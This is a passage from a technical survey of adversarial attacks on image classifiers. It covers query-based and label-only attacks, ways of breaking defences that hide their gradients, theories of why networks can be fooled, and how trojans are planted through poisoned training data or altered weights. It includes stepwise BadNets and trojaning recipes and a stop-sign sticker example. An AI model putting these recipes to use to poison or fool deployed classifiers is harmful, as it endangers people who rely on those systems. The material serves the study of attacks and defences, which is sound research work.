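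| Goal and budget | OPS on the surrogate | OPS on the victims | PGD on the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 99.8% | 71.9% | 6.2% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 96.4% | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| A chosen label, 16/255 | 100% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that success at 16/255 may reflect general damage to the image rather than a weakness the networks share. Damage of that size can't be the whole explanation, because PGD had the same budget and fooled the victims only 6.2% of the time. Their figures show that perturbations rarely transfer between ordinary networks when they are small or must produce a chosen label.

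The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. When the same researchers ran plain PGD on a Swin-B network trained to resist attacks, the perturbations fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time at 16/255, more often than OPS did using the ordinary ResNet-50 as its surrogate.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the victim returns its scores, the attacker can measure the slope directly. The attacker raises one input value by a small amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

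$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is a list with a 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 536,406 for a 299-by-299 photograph. A 100-step PGD attack on the smaller image would need 614,400 queries. ZOO, an attack from 2017, uses this method but saves queries by updating only a few values at a time.

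Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once in random directions. The attacker draws *m* directions *u*<sub>j</sub>, with every entry from a standard normal distribution, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\, u_j$$

Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative one. If the loss is locally linear in *n* inputs, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is about

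$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (n+1)/m}}$$

For a 32-by-32 image, an estimate from 50 directions takes 100 queries and has a cosine of 0.13 with the true gradient. That is a poor estimate, but it is seven times better than a random direction. The errors also partly cancel over successive steps. If the slope stayed constant, 100 such steps would use 10,000 queries and combine 5,000 directions, giving a cosine of 0.79.

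An attacker using NES can take a first step after 100 queries, but NES gets no more information per query than finite differences, which would give the exact gradient of a linear loss after 6,144 queries. Attackers can reduce the number of queries either method needs by changing blocks of pixels together. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels leave only 192 values to measure, although the attacker then misses any detail finer than a block.

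### Attacks that see only the label

A small change to an image usually leaves its predicted label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels has no slope to measure. Label-only attacks instead start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original image.

The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. It takes a small random step sideways, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. The image gradually moves along the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones, and ends up close to the original.

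HopSkipJump estimates a direction instead:

1. Search between the original and a misclassified image, halving the interval each time, until the current image lies almost on the boundary.
2. Add small random changes *u*<sub>j</sub> to it and query the label of each result.
3. Average the *u*<sub>j</sub>, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and those that give the correct label as negative.
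4. Step in the resulting direction, away from the correct label, then return to step 1.

At the boundary, a label is almost as informative as a score. On a locally flat boundary with 3,072 inputs, 100 label queries give a direction with a cosine of about 0.14, slightly better than the 0.13 that NES gets from 100 score queries. NES uses two queries per direction, while HopSkipJump needs only one because its starting point is known to lie on the boundary, although it needs extra queries to find the boundary again after each step.

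Tramèr and colleagues conclude that label-only attacks can perform as well as gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving.

### Square Attack

Square Attack needs the classifier's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, shifts the colours inside it to the edge of the ℓ∞ budget, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares start large and shrink over time. Every query tests an image that could itself be adversarial, so no query is used only to estimate a gradient.

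The square shape probably helps because convolutional networks respond to local patterns. Independent random changes to neighbouring pixels mostly cancel out, but a uniform shift over a square does not. The attack only compares losses, so it also works on models whose gradients are useless, which is one reason AutoAttack includes it.

### When the gradient misleads

An attacker with white-box access can still fail if the gradient doesn't show how the loss changes over useful distances. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients when it follows from the design of a defence. They describe three kinds:

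- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random choices for each query, so the gradient for one choice may not fit the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the chain, and 100 slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003.

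If the gradients are stochastic, the attacker averages them over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence is a long chain of computations, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through it by searching over a different variable *z* that produces images the defence leaves unchanged.

The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a similar function that has a derivative. If a preprocessing step *r* returns an image close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

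$$\nabla_x f(r(x)) \approx \nabla_{x'} f(x') \,\Big|_{x' = r(x)}$$

Suppose a defence rounds each input to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The classifier has two inputs and computes the score 2*r*₁ − 2*r*₂ + 0.6 from the rounded values, and a positive score means a correct answer. The inputs are 0.40 and 0.60, and the perturbation budget is 0.03. A tiny change to either input leaves its rounded value at 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never changes the inputs. BPDA treats the slope of the rounding as 1 and gets a gradient of (2, −2), so the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second by 0.01 per step.

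| Step | Inputs | Rounded inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.25, 0.75 | −0.4 |

The score doesn't change for two steps and then drops below zero. Finite differences would also have found the right direction if the attacker had used a change of 0.03 rather than a tiny one. On this image, the rounding helped the attacker. Without it, the same perturbation would only have reduced the score from 0.2 to 0.08. But both inputs were close to a rounding threshold, and crossing it turned a change of 0.03 into one of 0.25.

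Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. Using the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective, and against one defence it didn't work at all.

### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that these defences resisted white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The developers of one of the six had intended it as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. The other two defences involved training the classifier on adversarial examples, and the claims about them held up.

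Tramèr and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 on thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened all of them. The table gives four examples from the two studies, all with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | What hid the gradient | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts each value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
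| Random resizing and padding | Random choices for each query | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long chain of computation that cleans the image | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Sets all but the largest outputs in each layer to zero | 13.1% | 0% |

The paper that proposed the random-resizing defence called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging over those choices was enough to defeat it. The k-Winners-Take-All network was harder to attack because tiny changes to the input switch different units on and off, so each gradient is correct only very close to the point where it was computed. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which took about two million gradient computations per image.

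Combining these defences with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, often made that training less effective, because a network trained on the output of a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a strong one. The new attack reduced the combined k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. For thermometer encoding, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% without any encoding.

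A defence can count as circumvented and still keep some of its accuracy. One of the thirteen defences used adversarially trained detectors, and the attack lowered the accuracy of its two versions from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower either figure much further.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

Nearly all of the thirteen defences had already faced an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. But many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but chose them separately for each defence.

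One defence adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift unusually. It catches PGD examples because the classifier is too confident about them, and Carlini–Wagner examples because they lie too close to the decision boundary. The attackers instead chose an ordinary image from another category and used PGD to make the adversarial example's logits match that image's. The defence's reported detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these examples. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

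An attacker could beat another defence without perturbing the image. The defence drew random samples for each query and misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so the attacker could resubmit the same image until the answer was wrong. At 5% per try, 14 tries give a better-than-even chance of success.

A third defence computed the logarithm of an exponential. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. The defence failed once the attackers removed the step.

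Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, a claim that a later section compares with what AI agents can now do.

### Signs of a hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence only hides its gradient. None of these should occur if the white-box attack is working properly. A claim in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) is a good test case. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network outputs a label, chosen partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7, compared with 5.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

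| Sign | Network trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | No result reported |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | Yes: accuracy was 8.3% under transfer and 55.8% under PGD |
| An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success | Probably: PGD failed on more than half the images at a very large budget |
| Random sampling finds examples that gradient attacks miss | No result reported |
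| A larger budget doesn't increase success | Nearly: accuracy was 71.2% at a budget of 0.5 and 69.1% at 2 |

A budget of 7 is about 21 times the average distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. An ordinary ResNet-18 also kept 46.1% accuracy under this PGD attack. A weak attack seems a more likely reason than the architecture, which is the explanation Zou and colleagues give.

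The paper's ℓ∞ results show that the ℓ2 attack missed most of the available adversarial examples. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 3.5, so an ℓ2 budget of 7 permits every perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 does. Under ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255, the network's accuracy was 4.2%. Its true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7 therefore can't be much above 4%, far below the 55.8% reported under the ℓ2 attack.

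Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, and that its advantage almost disappears under stronger attacks. They still see a practical benefit in forcing attackers to go beyond standard PGD. That benefit looks small, since an attacker can use an ordinary network as a surrogate. Training one took about 20 minutes on a single processor, compared with 300 minutes for the defended network.

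Zou and colleagues' combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training may provide some real robustness. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it kept 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.1% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it did slightly worse than adversarial training alone under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss (18.0% against 19.0%). Zou and colleagues did not tailor an attack to either version.

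Even if the defence had shown none of the five signs, it could still have been obfuscating gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, and Popovic (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticises using the list to test defences that add random noise.

### What the attack really requires

An attacker can create adversarial examples without the victim model's gradient. The attacker needs a direction that raises the victim's loss, and the gradient is just the most efficient way to find one. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient in a single backward pass. Without it, the attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the model, or use a surrogate model and accept a larger perturbation and a lower success rate. Hiding the gradient therefore makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't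 remove them.

The attacker still needs information about how the victim responds, either from the victim or from a model that behaves like it. In the tests on production cars, the attacker had little information from either source, and most of the patterns had no effect.

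## Why can a cleanly trained classifier be fooled?

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for three facts: a tiny change to an input can flip the classifier's answer, random noise of the same size almost never does, and a change computed on one network often fools another. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2013, and each fits some of these facts better than others.

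### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. A classifier with errors spread this way would pass any ordinary test, but an attacker could still find an error near almost every image.

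*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that nobody has described how training would create such pockets. The original experiments don't fit the idea well either. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits, computed perturbations on a network trained on one half, and enlarged each perturbation to an average change of 0.1 per pixel. These perturbations caused errors on 22% to 50% of digits in networks trained on the other half, while random noise of the same size caused errors on about 3%. If the errors were isolated points, the enlarged perturbations should usually have missed them.

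Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along the signed gradient and found that the wrong label persisted over a wide, unbroken range of ε. They also tested an ensemble of twelve networks, since averaging should remove errors peculiar to individual networks. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of digits under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite cause, that networks are too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but this linearity lets the effects of thousands of small input changes add up, as in the earlier example with 3,072 inputs. This also explains transfer, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and are sensitive to similar directions.

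"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by making adversarial digits on a deep network and giving them to two simpler classifiers. One was linear, and the other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. On digits that both the deep network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network also had much lower confidence when it was wrong. FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence on those digits was 1.2%.

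*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. The networks' outputs changed slope more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. However, a loss can change slope many times and still rise steadily, so this result rules out strict linearity but not the weaker claim that small effects add up.

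A bigger problem with the linear explanation is that a linear classifier with many inputs isn't necessarily easy to fool. Suppose every image is either all black or all white. A classifier that adds up the 3,072 values is linear, but an attacker would have to change every value by half the brightness range to fool it. The classifier in the earlier example was fragile because its score of 0.6 was tiny compared with 30.72, the gap between the highest and lowest scores its weights could produce. The linear explanation doesn't explain why trained networks rely on such weak signals.

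### A few errors, close to everything

Another explanation is geometric. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, one network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then ran PGD, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true class could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

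They proved that any classifier with a few errors on these spheres has this problem. On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. But even a cap that covers a small share μ of the sphere has to reach almost to the equator. The largest possible average distance to an error is roughly

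$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

A classifier that makes no errors at all has no adversarial examples. A simpler network, suited to spheres, reached a perfect solution when given unlimited training points. When it was trained on a million points, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but it still had adversarial examples.

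Geometry constrains a classifier's errors less on images than on spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest error. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3, so geometry doesn't force the network's errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

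Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region of inputs that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

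Here λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance along the *j*th principal direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if a 32-by-32 colour image varies equally in every direction. The result was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. A region that extends across nearly every dimension should pass close to any image.

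This account predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions, which lie further from a random point. Both predictions held across 18 networks, although even the most robust ones had a dimension of about 250. But the two measurements aren't independent. If a small step from random noise reaches a region, the images sampled there are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension may therefore mostly reflect how close the errors are.

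### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Networks have more nearby errors than the geometric results require. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses these patterns too.

For two classes with labels *y* = ±1, they call a function *f* of the image a useful feature if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

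$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a faint pattern makes certain pixels brighter by 2/255 in pictures of cats and darker by 2/255 in pictures of dogs. The pattern is useful because a network can add it up over thousands of pixels to tell cats from dogs. But it isn't robust, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can turn the cat version of the pattern into the dog version.

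To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next category in the list.
3. Use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to push the image towards the target label. This changes each value by about two brightness levels on average.
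4. Give the altered image its target label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
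|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Its rule labels each image as the next category, so every cat in the training set is labeled "deer". A network that learned only from what people can see would call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. Instead, the network got 43.7% right, compared with the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that is also true of ordinary images.

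A second experiment removed fragile features from the training images. The researchers started from randomly chosen images and altered them until an attack-resistant network responded to them as it did to the originals. A network trained normally on the altered images had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 21.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% after normal training on the originals. The attack-resistant network had a robust accuracy of 70.9%, so filtering the data recovered less than a third of its robustness.

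This account also explains transfer, because separate networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

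A perturbation could also carry faint traces of features that people see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training with random targets and 6.8% after training with fixed-rule targets. Visible features therefore explain part of the random-target result, but Goh found no sign that they explain the fixed-rule result.

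Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. The attack fools the victim *f* while keeping ten other networks *f*<sub>i</sub>, trained on the same data from different random starts, on the correct label:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(f; x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i; x+\delta, y)$$

Nakkiran then repeated the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10, taking the next category as the target, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

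| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victim gives the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A separately trained network gives the target label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images gives the correct label on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the next category instead | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploited errors specific to the attacked network. A new network trained on the mislabelled pictures learned from their visible content, as a person would, and called cats deer. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, though the reverse was true in a test with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. How heavily a network relies on fragile features evidently depends on the set-up.

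Nakkiran also showed how training can create a bug. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained to fit 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

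Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that a network trained on them learned nothing useful, which supports their view that examples transfer because networks share features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both kinds and calls those that don't come from useful features "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Ordinary PGD probably finds both kinds, since a new network also assigned the target label to about half of its examples in Nakkiran's test.

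The wrong-label experiment can be turned into an attack on training. Nakkiran points out that if the altered images keep their correct labels, the new network should learn shifted labels. By this argument, someone who can imperceptibly change every CIFAR-10 training image could make the trained network give shifted labels to 43.7% of ordinary test images, for example labeling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

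### Features in superposition

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how networks store information. This work uses "feature" differently, to mean a concept, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction among a layer's outputs. A layer with *m* outputs has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than *m* features, some must overlap. This is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 numbers.

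If the layer's output is *h* = Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>, where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub> its direction, scaled to length 1, then reading out feature *j* gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

A feature's readout includes interference from other features that overlap with it. On ordinary images this interference stays small because few features are active at once. Suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises all 101 by 0.1 raises the readout by 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.6, six times as much as by raising that feature alone. Small effects add up as they do in the linear explanation, but here they come from the network's learned features.

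The theory predicts that less overlap means fewer adversarial examples, and that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) confirmed both predictions in small artificial networks. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When classes had to share dimensions, the transfer rate was 5% if the training inputs were uncorrelated and each network learned its own arrangement, and 98% if strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

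Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would shift the logits of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation is partly a result of the design, because when two numbers determine all ten logits, the changes in two logits generally determine the changes in the other eight. The two-dimensional network's clean accuracy was also only 58.7%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

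Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real network, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate a layer's outputs into individual features, reconstructed the outputs of robust networks more accurately. This is consistent with robust networks having less superposition, but also with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that stops using fragile features has fewer features to store.

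### Would more data help?

Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier theoretical model in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the input dimension. If networks can be fooled because they have too little training data, training them on far more images should make them harder to fool.

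Classifiers trained on more data are harder to fool, but only slightly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the average attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the first figure may partly reflect size. At 22 billion images, the fitted success rate is still about 23%.

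These attacks used coloured masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style rather than gradients, so the figures may not apply to PGD. Salvatore and colleagues' results for CLIP, a model trained on a large set of images and captions, are more relevant. The region of images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, about as many as the region for a string of random letters.

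### A weakness without an attacker

None of these explanations requires anyone to tamper with the model. Fragile patterns occur in clean data, and a network learns them because they improve its accuracy. Crowded features and memorised labelling mistakes also come from ordinary training. The weakness is present when training ends, and a gradient attack only has to find it. A buyer could verify every training image and every step of the training run, and PGD might still fool the classifier on nearly every input.

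## How is a trojan put into a model, and what can its trigger be?

Ordinary training leaves a classifier open to adversarial examples, but someone has to insert a trojan. They usually do this by training the model on doctored images that teach it a hidden rule.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer sends the architecture and the training images, gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if the network does well on test images that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer can pass this test and still plant a trojan:

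1. Choose a trigger, such as a yellow square, and a target label, such as "speed limit".
2. Copy a random share of the training images.
3. Stamp the trigger on the copies and give them the target label.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger.

The single-layer network from the first section shows why this works. Its training gradient is the error term multiplied by the image, so if a pixel is black (0) in every clean image and white (1) in every stamped copy, only the stamped copies change that pixel's weights. They raise its weight for the target label. On a clean image, the network multiplies that weight by zero, so it has no effect.

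The simplest trigger Gu and colleagues tested was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in MNIST images. They tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a different target digit. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of digits stamped with the pixel got the target label. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training set. Increasing that share made the trigger more reliable but also caused more errors on clean digits.

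They also trained a network to classify every stamped digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. It did this for 99.4% of stamped digits, and its accuracy on clean digits was 99.5%, the same as that of a network without a trojan. A single-layer network couldn't learn this rule. Its trigger pixel adds a fixed amount to each of the ten logits, whatever the digit is. To shift every digit up by one, each amount would have to be larger than the one before it, which is impossible because 9 wraps around to 0. The deeper network must have learned to combine the trigger with the digit.

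For traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used a detector trained on 8,612 US images and three triggers the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
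| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall accuracy would reassure most customers, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, so a customer who checked each category might become suspicious.

The training images contained only digitally added squares, but the trojan also worked on a real object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

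Some of a trojan's effect can survive retraining for another task. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger sticker lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The same sticker lowered a clean network's accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

### A trigger computed from the model

BadNets needs training data, which the publishers of a model often keep to themselves. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who downloads a finished model, alters it and publishes the result. The attacker makes substitutes for the missing data and lets the model determine the trigger's colours:

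1. Choose the trigger's shape and position, and a well-connected neuron in a middle layer.
2. Use gradient descent to find the colours inside that shape that excite the neuron most.
3. For each category, use gradient descent again to make an image that the model assigns to it with high confidence.
4. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on these images, with their own labels when they are plain and the target label when they carry the trigger.

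Step 2 uses a gradient with respect to the input, as an adversarial attack does, but it aims at a neuron inside the network. If *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is the output of neuron *j* and *v*<sub>j</sub> the high value that the attacker wants, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_j \big(v_j - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

and changes only the pixels inside the trigger. For one neuron in a face recognition network, this raised the output from 0 to 107. Retraining then only has to connect a neuron that already responds strongly to the trigger with the target label. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo worked poorly, because it had a small effect on many neurons and a large effect on none.

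A trigger shaped like the Apple logo and covering 7% of the picture made the face network name the target person for 95.5% of faces from the original data and for every face from an outside collection. Clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. In a separate comparison of trigger sizes, a trigger covering 10% of the picture always worked and did not reduce clean accuracy, while one covering 4% worked 71.5% of the time and reduced clean accuracy to 55.2%.

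Liu and colleagues also tried optimising the trigger directly for the target's output, much as the makers of the toaster patch did. That left no later layers to retrain, and the trigger worked on only 18.7% of the original faces, compared with 100% for the trigger optimised for an inner neuron. The higher success rate evidently came mostly from the altered weights. But this is a weak test of adversarial patches, because the procedure optimises the pattern on an otherwise blank input rather than over many photographs.

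The attack didn't need the original training run, but making the substitute faces took 5,000 minutes on a laptop, or about three and a half days. The paper's text, however, says the attack takes less than a day.

### Blended patterns and ordinary glasses

When a model learns its trigger from examples, the attacker is free to choose almost any pattern. One formula covers both a solid sticker and a faint overlay:

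$$x' = (1 - m)\, x + m\, k$$

Here *k* is the trigger pattern and *m* is its opacity at each pixel. For a square BadNets sticker, *m* is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. For a blended trigger, *m* has the same low value everywhere, so the pattern covers the image like a watermark.

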